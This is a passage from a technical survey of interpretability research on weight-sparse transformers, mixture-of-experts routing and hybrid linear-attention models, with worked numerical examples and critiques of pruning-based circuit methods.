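where λ sets the cost of keeping a node. Since mᵢ jumps from 0 to 1, its slope gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. At the end it adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a chosen task loss, which makes circuits from different models comparable.

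At equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were on average roughly 16 times smaller than those in the dense models. When the researchers removed each circuit from the otherwise intact model, performance on the task collapsed. In a post with the same title as the paper (2025), Leo Gao emphasised that the circuits are global. Unlike an attribution graph, each covers every prompt in a task.

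### Closing a string

Python code can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark and has to close it with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. The token embedding marks single quotes in one channel and double quotes in another.
2. Two hidden units in the first dense block combine these channels. One is active for either kind of quote, and the other is positive for one kind and negative for the other.
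3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first unit's signal as its key and the second unit's as its value. It therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the last token.
4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

Suppose the key is 4 at the opening quote and 0 at other tokens, the query is always 1, and the value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote. With two other tokens after the opening quote, the head's weight on the quote is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2) ≈ 0.96, so it copies 0.96 or −0.96. With 100 other tokens, the weight falls to 0.35, which weakens the signal but leaves its sign correct.

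In the actual model, the query is only approximately constant. Fixing it at one value across ordinary training text raised the loss 18 per cent as much as removing the head's output did. The simple description therefore leaves out a little of what the head does elsewhere.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to close a list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. An attention head in layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and writes the result to channel 1249 as an estimate of nesting depth. Attention in layer 4 then compares this estimate with a threshold to choose between a single and a double closing bracket.

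An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. The table shows this with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | single | single |
| Nested list | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | double | double |
| Nested list with long rows | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | single | double |
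| Comment with three opening brackets, then a flat list | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | double | single |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of error, then found both in the full model. On long nested lists, the model wrongly predicted a single bracket, and these errors varied with the value of channel 1249. A misleading code comment made it close a flat list with two brackets. These are the paper's most convincing results, because an explanation derived from a pruned model correctly predicted unfamiliar behaviour in the unpruned one.

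The long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Those models may use the same mechanism, but the shared error doesn't show that their circuits match, because any network that estimates depth by averaging would have this weakness.

The bracket circuit is much less tidy than the string circuit. The part described above involves 6 channels with 283 edges. The researchers left out another 11 attention channels and 48 hidden units, which account for 1,217 edges, so their description covers about a fifth of the circuit's edges.

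A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token where the code assigns its value. When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. As in an induction head, an earlier head writes a label that a later one looks up. Gao and colleagues considered this explanation only partial.

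### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same while the total grows, training can choose from more possible connections.

However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as a dense model of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on anything else. A program that skips the zeros but uses the slower circuits can therefore match the speed of dense multiplication only if fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that skipping the zeros became faster below 1 per cent,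 because fetching scattered weights also takes time. Training takes further computation because the procedure needs gradients for the zero weights to decide which connections to restore.

The researchers also struggled to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge. Gao doubted that anyone would ever train a frontier model this way. Instead, he hoped for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, from which researchers could learn what to look for in larger ones.

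### Bridges to a dense model

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it and connected the two with bridges. At each layer, one learned map translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another translates it back. Besides the usual prediction loss, training uses two kinds of penalty:

- The translated activity should match the other model's actual activity.
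- If one model processes a text up to some layer and the other takes over from there, the final prediction should match the dense model's.

The researchers then changed a single channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. For a string that opened with a double quote, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have after a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

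This is causal evidence that the translated directions affect the dense model's output, but the researchers called it preliminary, and it covers two channels they selected by hand. The bridges also compare the models only between layers. The dense model could calculate the same result differently within a layer, so the sparse circuit may not describe the dense model's own connections.

### Circuits the full model does not use

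In February 2026, Jacob Drori, a participant in Anthropic's fellows programme, repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the question mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

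The circuits looked interpretable, but Drori found four signs that they could misrepresent the model.

He first gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, in which the word after a male name and an action had to be "is" and the word after a female name had to be "when". The pruned model was more than 95 per cent accurate with about 30 nodes. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsense task was harder, but not by much. The algorithm has a huge number of possible sets of nodes in which to find one that works. A model with 10,000 nodes, for example, contains about 4 × 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30.

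A circuit can also omit an attention pattern that the model relies on. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned model it attends equally to every token. The pruned model still works because the remaining value nodes are close to zero except at names, so only the name contributes much to the average.

Pruning changed the roles of some nodes. One was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original. Another identified questions after pruning, although its activity at the end of a sentence had not distinguished them before. Pruning can also change roles in dense models. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30 per cent of the hidden units in GPT-2's dense blocks. All 26 heads of the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John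 remained, but the heads that had copied the right name now made the model less likely to choose it. The model chose correctly only 17.7 per cent of the time.

The fourth problem was that pruned circuits could fail on prompts unlike those used for pruning. For a sentence of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should predict "him", to match Leo. Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can then succeed by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first name or the one that doesn't match the second. These rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model was still right on 81 per cent of such sentences, so it cannot have relied only on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct answer a probability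 near zero on same-gender sentences.

Drori set the nodes outside the circuit to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. He chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. His results therefore do not measure how unfaithful the original circuits were. He also wrote that they show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. His objections are somewhat weaker for the bracket circuit because it predicted errors in the unpruned model, but researchers have to test such predictions separately for each circuit.

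### Errors that cancel

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the output. Suppose the full model's stream has a component of 3 in the direction of the correct answer and a length of 30 in all other directions together. Dividing by the total length leaves about 0.1 for the answer. A circuit might keep a component of only 0.3 for the answer and 0.4 for the rest, for a total length of 0.5. After normalisation the answer's component is 0.6, about six times as large as in the full model, although the circuit lost nine tenths of the answer's original signal.

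Drori prevented this by fixing the scaling factors at their values in the full model, which made the circuits much larger. The circuits from his larger model then generalised better to same-gender sentences, but those from a smaller model generalised worse, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

A commenter who works on splitting networks into simpler components described a more general way for pruning to go wrong. Suppose three nodes add 2, 3 and −3 to the score of the correct answer. Removing the second and third together leaves the score at 2, so the first node looks like the whole circuit. But removing only the second lowers the score to −1, and removing only the third raises it to 5. Both nodes affect the score, but the pruning algorithm can delete them together because it chooses all the deletions at once.

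The commenter proposed removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or letting an adversary choose the most damaging subset. A faithful circuit should pass either test. The adversary must choose one subset for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it could exploit accidental noise in each text and break even a good circuit.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit search starts with a chosen task, so it can miss what a weight does elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights across all the text a model might process. They set one weight to zero, found the passages where predictions changed most, and gave them to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short computer functions, each a hypothesis about where the weight matters.

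To test a function f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f is true and calculated

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where f is true. The recovery, (L_∅ − L_f)/(L_∅ − L₀), is the fraction of the added loss that this restoration removes. The inverse is the same fraction when the weight is restored only where f is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where f is true brings the loss back to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where f is false gives 2.009, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9.

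A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true for at most half of the tokens. A function that picked half the tokens at random would score about 0.5. The table gives the percentage of the dense blocks' nonzero weights that passed on text the language model had not seen.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
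| Drori's story model, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version listed at ICML 2026, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These figures match the column for one sample. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models.

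Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. But the percentages refer only to nonzero weights, and about 98 per cent of the sparse model's weights are zero. If both models had a million weights, the sparse one would have about 1,900 interpretable weights and the dense one 15,000. The advantage of sparsity is that interpretable weights make up a larger share of the weights the network uses, even though there are fewer of them.

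Looking at a unit's individual weights can show distinctions that are not visible in its activity. One hidden unit in the code model seemed simply to detect numbers, but some of its nine nonzero input weights mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two-digit or three-digit ones. In Drori's sparse model, a unit that responded to verbs such as "whispered" had separate weights that suppressed it for verbs of thinking, such as "believed".

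Pruning can mislead when the effects of several deletions cancel out. Changing one weight in an intact network avoids this problem but, like other ablations, can still miss weights whose role is duplicated elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also acknowledged that their functions predict when a weight matters, not what it computes. The result also depends on which functions are allowed. For a weight in the string circuit, the best function using only the current token scored −0.98. The score rose to 0.83 when functions could also use the previous eight tokens, because the current token alone does not show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string.

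### Adding sparsity to a trained model

Several groups have tried to avoid the cost of sparse training by starting from a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximated each weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. With the input h written as a row, the layer computes

hW ≈ Σᵢ (h · aᵢ) bᵢ

where aᵢ is a column of A and bᵢ a row of B. Each term acts as a small unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others, so an investigator can remove it separately.

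Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and dense-block matrices of GPT-2 small in this way. After brief further training, the model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens of text, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits found in the sparsely trained model did little or no harm, so those circuits were not necessary for the task. The comparison is a weak test of OpenAI's approach, because about 32 per cent of the weights in both models were nonzero, far more than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also applied their method to the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices.

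*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a way to remove attention connections from a trained model without raising its loss. The resulting circuits were orders of magnitude smaller than those in dense models, though the paper warns against treating them as complete explanations.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a trained vision transformer divided its weights into more separate groups but did not simplify its computation. At matched fidelity, circuits in four pruned versions contained slightly more of the network's nodes than circuits in the dense original. Some of this difference may come from the measurement, because pruned networks tolerate further ablation less well. Still, the result suggests that it matters whether a network learns its task with few connections or has them removed after training.

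### Limiting activity instead of weights

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept all the weights but limited how many hidden units could be active. Each dense block in their five-layer model has 8,192 hidden units, and only the 8 most active at each token pass on their output. Mixture-of-experts models similarly switch off whole groups of units, but mainly to save computation.

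The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe a hidden unit and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with as many hidden units as the sparse one reached 67 per cent, so the extra units explain only a small part of the improvement.

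Because the model's units are known and mostly interpretable, it can also be used to test methods for finding features. The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer and compared the learned vectors with those of the real units. The average cosine with the closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. This supports the choice of transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the match is only rough, even in a small network whose activity has exactly the form a transcoder assumes.

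## Mixture-of-experts and hybrid models: different parts for different inputs

Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer has to calculate all of its hidden units before it can pass on the few most active ones. A mixture-of-experts layer instead replaces the dense block with many separate networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token before any of them run. Skipping the others saves most of the computation.

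Hybrid models change the attention half of the transformer layer, replacing most of the attention with layers that compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size. Mixture-of-experts and hybrid models both have distinct parts, but only the hybrid's parts differ in kind before training begins.

### How the router chooses

The router is a matrix W_r with one row for each expert. For a token with the vector x, it calculates a score for every expert and, like an attention head, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

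gᵢ = softmax(W_r x)ᵢ

The layer then runs only the k experts with the largest weights. If T is the set of chosen experts and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer adds

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the experts in T

to the residual stream. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer adds 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.

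Without some correction, training tends to favour a few experts. An expert that is slightly better at the start receives more tokens, learns more from them and attracts still more. The usual remedy is an additional loss, whose terms *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines. For N experts it is

α N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the loss. With four experts and one expert per token, an even division gives 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1, multiplied by α. Sending every token to the same expert with a weight near 1 gives 4. The fraction fᵢ is a count and has no slope, so gradient descent acts through Pᵢ and lowers the weights of the busiest experts most.

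This loss also affects what the router can respond to. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) considered tokens whose vectors share a component μ, so that x = μ + ξ. This component adds the same amounts, W_r μ, to every token's scores and so pushes all the tokens towards the same experts. In a simplified model, they proved that balanced routing requires μ to add equally to every expert's score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, so μ has no effect on routing. If a training batch contains only medical text, the topic is part of μ, so the loss discourages routing by topic.

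In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the token vectors became more alike with depth, and the router suppressed the direction they shared. Trinity-Mini, trained without this loss, showed no such suppression. But it also used a different optimiser, and its token vectors did not become more alike, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

### From vowels to a trillion parameters

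Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). They wanted to divide a task among several networks so that learning one part would not disturb another. If d is the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert i and pᵢ its weight, the obvious error to minimise is

‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Each expert then has to compensate for what the others get wrong, so many experts become involved in every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert with the target separately, as in

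Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

which rewards the system for giving each case to the expert that already handles it best. They trained their networks with a logarithmic variant of this error, and the experts divided up a task of telling vowels apart. Every expert still ran on every training case, so the method saved no computation.

In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues used the idea to save computation, building layers with up to thousands of experts and running only a few for each input. Later transformers used the same design. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, uses 2 of 8 experts, gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32, and OLMoE-1B-7B, a fully open research model, uses 8 of 64.

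For Mistral Large 4, released in November 2026, Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters and 1.05 trillion in total. Each token therefore uses

52 / 1,050 ≈ 4.95 per cent

of the parameters. At one multiplication and one addition per weight, this takes about 104 billion operations per token, where a dense network of the same size would need 2.1 trillion. It saves no memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

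The share of active parameters differs from the share of active experts because attention and the token embeddings are outside the experts. Mistral Small 4, the smaller of Mistral's models, has 128 experts, of which 4 are active per token, and 119 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active. Each token therefore uses 3.1 per cent of the experts but about 5 per cent of the parameters. If A is the number of parameters, in billions, that always run and X the number in the experts, then A + X = 119 and A + X/32 = 6. This gives about 117 billion parameters in the experts and, allowing for rounding, between 2 and 3 billion outside them.

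### What the experts specialise in

Mistral's researchers checked whether Mixtral routes text to different experts by topic and saw no obvious pattern. Other developers have reported that different experts process texts from different fields. The results of three studies from 2026 still conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argued that experts specialise in narrow tasks. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it added the longest vector to the residual stream, and asked a language model for a one-sentence description. A second language model then used the description to distinguish 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which other experts were active. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8 for most of the hundreds of experts they tested. One expert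 in OLMoE closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completed chemical suffixes such as "-amine". One in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the provinces and districts of Iran.

They also grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was greatest with 5,000 clusters, which they took as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad topics. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because merging clusters can only reduce this kind of difference, so finer clusters would tend to score higher anyway.

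In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that most experts have several unrelated specialities. One expert, for example, was active for both instructions to a C compiler and herbs and spices. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features would fall into one group if the expert covered a single topic, and into 16.6 groups on average if they were unrelated. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, which are closer to the figure for unrelated features.

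Lasy and colleagues suggested that having one expert handle unrelated inputs reduces interference. Compiler instructions and spices rarely occur together, so one expert can process both without confusing them, much as features in superposition can share units if they are rarely active at once. But the inputs may be more related than they seem. An expert might apply the same operation to both, which grouping them by meaning would not reveal.

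The high scores that Herbst and colleagues reported do not rule this out. The 20 strongest passages may show only an expert's main role, just as a feature visualisation may show only one of the things that excite a polysemantic unit. The test was also fairly easy. With 10 positive and 10 negative passages, answering "active" every time already gives an F1 score of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, for which the same strategy scores 0.26:

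| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' descriptions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Descriptions based on many features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Descriptions that cover several specialities predict the routing better, but they still miss much of it.

Wang and colleagues doubted that routing follows human categories at all. Since the router is a single matrix, tokens with similar vectors must receive similar scores, and they confirmed this in five models. But different vectors can also receive similar scores, so explaining the routing would require explaining how the model arranges its vectors.

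Their most striking test used solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 models. They ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the experts that handled 80 per cent of the tokens in each solution. When two writers solved the same problem, their solutions shared about 60 per cent of these experts, no more than when one writer solved two different problems. The way a solution was written apparently affected routing at least as much as the problem did. But all the problems were mathematical, so the test provides little evidence about differences between broad subjects. When the researchers compared mathematical texts with general web pages, they did find differences in both the vectors and the experts used.

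Individual tokens influence the choice of experts most in the early layers. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. In the last layers, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost identical experts while the model processed them, but different ones when it generated its answers. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers hardly affected predictions within prompts but considerably harmed predictions of the answers, so researchers who examined only prompts would have dismissed experts that the model needs.

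### Cleaner units, more routes

Some evidence that routing makes a network easier to interpret comes from the hidden units inside the experts. Herbst and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech, from the activity of a single unit. Across 12 models, the classifiers did better with units in experts than with units in dense blocks, and the advantage was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. OLMoE outperformed a dense relative that uses seven times as many parameters per token, so the total number of parameters probably doesn't explain the advantage.

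Two choices in the design favoured the experts, however. The researchers took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gave OLMoE 1,024 candidates (64 experts in each of 16 layers), while a dense model has only one block per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, which excluded many inputs that might have activated a unit for some unrelated reason.

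Whole experts are also easy to switch off. According to Lasy and colleagues, other researchers have turned a model's refusals of unsafe requests on and off through a small set of experts, and have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code. These results show that those experts contribute to refusals or to code, but they may also do other things.

The argument on the other side is that the connections between experts allow a huge number of routes through the model. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) notes that many methods for dense models, including circuit analysis, do not transfer easily to mixture-of-experts models. In gpt-oss-20b, the router can choose 4 of 32 experts in 35,960 ways in each of the 24 layers, so a single token has 35,960²⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰⁹ possible routes. For a whole text, the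 exponent is multiplied by the number of tokens, as in the bound in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026). Real text uses only a tiny fraction of these routes. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* measures the variety of the routes that occur by their entropy.

Routing removes most of the network from the trace when an investigator wants to explain one prediction, but it makes the map of connections much larger when the goal is to explain the whole network. A dense model with 24 layers has 276 pairs of dense blocks in which the earlier block can affect the later one directly. gpt-oss-20b also has 24 layers, but it has 282,624 such pairs of experts (276 × 32 × 32), of which only 4,416 (276 × 4 × 4) are active at any one position.

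The router also complicates interventions. Suppose two experts have scores of 1.01 and 1.00 and only one can run. Raising the second score by 0.02 switches the layer to a different set of weights, and a slope calculated before the change does not predict the switch. If an investigator ablates an early feature and the output changes, the cause may be the loss of the feature itself or later routers selecting different experts in response. Rerunning the experiment with the original expert choices held fixed would help to separate these causes, much as freezing attention patterns does.

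### A running state of fixed size

An ordinary attention layer, also called softmax attention, stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text. A linear-attention layer instead adds each token to a matrix S, which stays the same size. In the simplest version,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

where kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the token's key, value and query, and oₜ is the layer's output before a final projection. State-space layers such as Mamba-2 come from a different line of research but use a closely related update, in which the old state first shrinks by a factor αₜ that depends on the input. Gated DeltaNet, a recent type of linear attention, also corrects what the state already returns for the new key:

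Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The number βₜ, also calculated from the input, sets how much of the correction to make.

For example, let the first token have the key (1, 0) and the value 3, and the second the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5. The factors α and β are both 1. Looking up each key afterwards gives:

| Memory | Result for the first key | Result for the second key |
|---|---|---|
| Separate entries, exact match | 3 | 5 |
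| Simple linear attention | 6 | 6.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 4.92 | 5 |

Gated DeltaNet returns the newest value exactly but distorts the older one because their keys overlap. Keys at right angles to each other would not interfere, but a state with d-dimensional keys can hold only d of them.

The mixing makes the state hard to trace. In softmax attention, an investigator can see how much weight each earlier token receives and can delete one token's key and value without changing the others. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, every later token alters what remains of an earlier one. Because the update is linear in the old state, unlike in Elman's network, an investigator can still divide a result exactly among the tokens. Of the 4.92 that the first key returns, 3 × (1 − 0.6²) = 1.92 comes from the first token and 5 × 0.6 = 3 from the second. Most of the result therefore comes from the wrong token, and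 a third token would change the division again. To remove one token, an investigator has to recalculate the state from that point onwards.

### The layers of Qwen3.5-9B

Because a fixed state blurs older entries, designers usually keep some softmax attention. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied Qwen3.5-9B, an Alibaba model of 2026 with 32 layers. Three Gated DeltaNet layers come before every softmax layer, and the pattern repeats eight times. Counting from 0 and reading from left to right, the order is:

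| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0–2 | 4–6 | 8–10 | 12–14 | 16–18 | 20–22 | 24–26 | 28–30 |
| then softmax attention | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 31 |

A feed-forward block follows the attention in every layer, as in an ordinary transformer.

### Which layers look things up

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested which parts of hybrid models retrieve information from a long text. They hid a fact in irrelevant text and asked three models for it. Switching off all the attention heads while the models generated their answers reduced accuracy to zero in all three, and repeating the text and the question did not restore it. In Jamba-Mini-1.6, keeping about 15 per cent of the heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval.

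Removing all of Jamba's attention lowered its score by about 42 points on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, but by only 6.6 points on a set of basic language tasks.

Michalak and Abreu's ablations show that retrieval needs attention, but not that it depends exclusively on attention, as they concluded. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. Removing only the first Gated DeltaNet layer (layer 0) reduced accuracy to 5 per cent, although every softmax attention layer was intact. Michalak and Abreu's reasoning would therefore also support the conclusion that retrieval takes place in layer 0.

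Layers 0 to 2 probably do not need memory for this task. When the researchers replaced the attention in those layers with a linear map that treats each token separately, and so has no memory, accuracy returned to 100 per cent. For this task, those layers only have to pass on each token's identity.

Layers 16 to 18 have a more specific role. The researchers ran two prompts with the same list, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger", and copied these layers' attention output at the last token from the first prompt into the second. Across 100 such pairs of prompts, the model answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's 99 per cent of the time. Copying the output of any other group of Gated DeltaNet layers had no effect. Copying the running states of layers 16 to 18 just before the last token worked equally well, so the states already contained the key to look up.

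Layer 19, the next softmax layer, uses this information to form its query and find the matching entry. Removing the output of layers 16 to 18 cut layer 19's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers compensated.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found a similar division of work on questions that need two steps. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to find "Alice" before "garden". In Nemotron-H, a hybrid from Nvidia, recurrent layers carried the intermediate name forward and attention layers turned it into the answer. Only 4 of the 28 layers that combine information across tokens use attention, but they accounted for 95 per cent of the rise in the answer's score.

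### Designed differences and learned roles

Swapping two experts in the same layer, along with their rows in the router's matrix, does not change the network's output. NETtalk's hidden units could be swapped in a similar way, along with their weights. Experts start with the same architecture but different random weights, so a diagram of the network cannot show which one will learn to close brackets. The two halves of AlexNet also shared an architecture. Training reliably led one half to handle colour and the other brightness, but either half could take either role.

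A softmax layer and a Gated DeltaNet layer cannot swap places in this way, because they are designed to compute different functions of the text. This difference lets us predict before training that exact lookup among many earlier tokens should depend on the softmax layers, since the fixed-size state of a Gated DeltaNet layer mixes its entries. The ablations support this prediction. But the eight softmax layers of Qwen3.5-9B all have the same design, so it took experiments to find that lookup starts at layer 19 and that the three layers before it supply the query. In the larger Qwen3.5-27B, several groups of layers jointly supply the query, and copying the output of any one group no longer redirects the answer.

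Jamba is both a hybrid and a mixture-of-experts model. Its 32 layers repeat a pattern of three state-space layers, one attention layer and four more state-space layers, and every other layer contains experts. We can tell from this layout where exact lookup can happen, but not what any expert does.

Even when a model's layers are built differently, their design may not fully determine what each does. Kale and colleagues tested seven hybrids by writing a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of them, this multiplied the odds of the new fact being the answer by between 1.3 and 2.7, so those recurrent layers were doing some retrieval. The other three showed no such shift, and neither architecture nor training explained which models showed it.

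## What the cases share, and whether findings carry over between architectures

The nine cases differ in their wiring, in what researchers could interpret and in how they tested their interpretations. In the table, an intervention is a change made inside the network to test an interpretation, so the random damage to NETtalk's weights does not count.

| Case | What connects to what | Do connections depend on the input? | What turned out readable | Method | Intervention? |
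|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk; family-tree network | Each layer to all of the next, apart from the family-tree network's separate groups | No | Patterns; in the family-tree network, weights of single units | Clustering; plotting weights | No |
| Elman's network; LSTM | Hidden units to hidden units one step later; each LSTM cell directly to itself | Only through the LSTM's gates | Patterns and directions; a few single cells | Clustering, principal components, coloured text | No |
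| LeCun's digit networks | Small patches to each unit, with shared weights | No | First-layer weights | Pictures of filters | No |
| AlexNet; InceptionV1 | Small patches, partly in separate branches | No | Units and some circuits | Feature visualisation, reading weights, rebuilding a circuit | Some |
| Residual networks | Each block to all later blocks through a running sum | No | Rough roles of blocks | Deleting and reordering blocks | Yes |
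| Transformers | Each position to all earlier ones; full connection in the dense blocks | Yes, in attention | Attention heads and the induction circuit | Multiplying weight matrices, ablation | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | As in other transformers | Yes, in attention | Directions, and circuits for single prompts | Attribution graphs | Yes |
| Weight-sparse transformers | As few as 1 in 1,000 of the usual connections | Yes, in attention | Circuits and some single weights | Pruning; removing one weight at a time | Yes |
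| Mixture-of-experts and hybrid models | Each token to a few experts; recurrent layers alternate with attention | Yes | Roles of some layers, and of experts in part | Describing experts; copying activity between prompts | Yes for layers, few for experts |

Researchers could often interpret single weights or units where the wiring kept signals apart, as in Hinton's person group, LeCun's first filters and the LSTM's memory cells. They mostly had to look at patterns or directions in networks where any unit could mix with any other, such as NETtalk and Elman's network.

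The evidence is stronger in the later rows, but this doesn't mean that deep networks are easier to interpret. Mozer and Smolensky were already removing units from small networks in the 1980s, and researchers could have tested NETtalk's clusters by intervention too.

### Buckner's contrast applied to transformers

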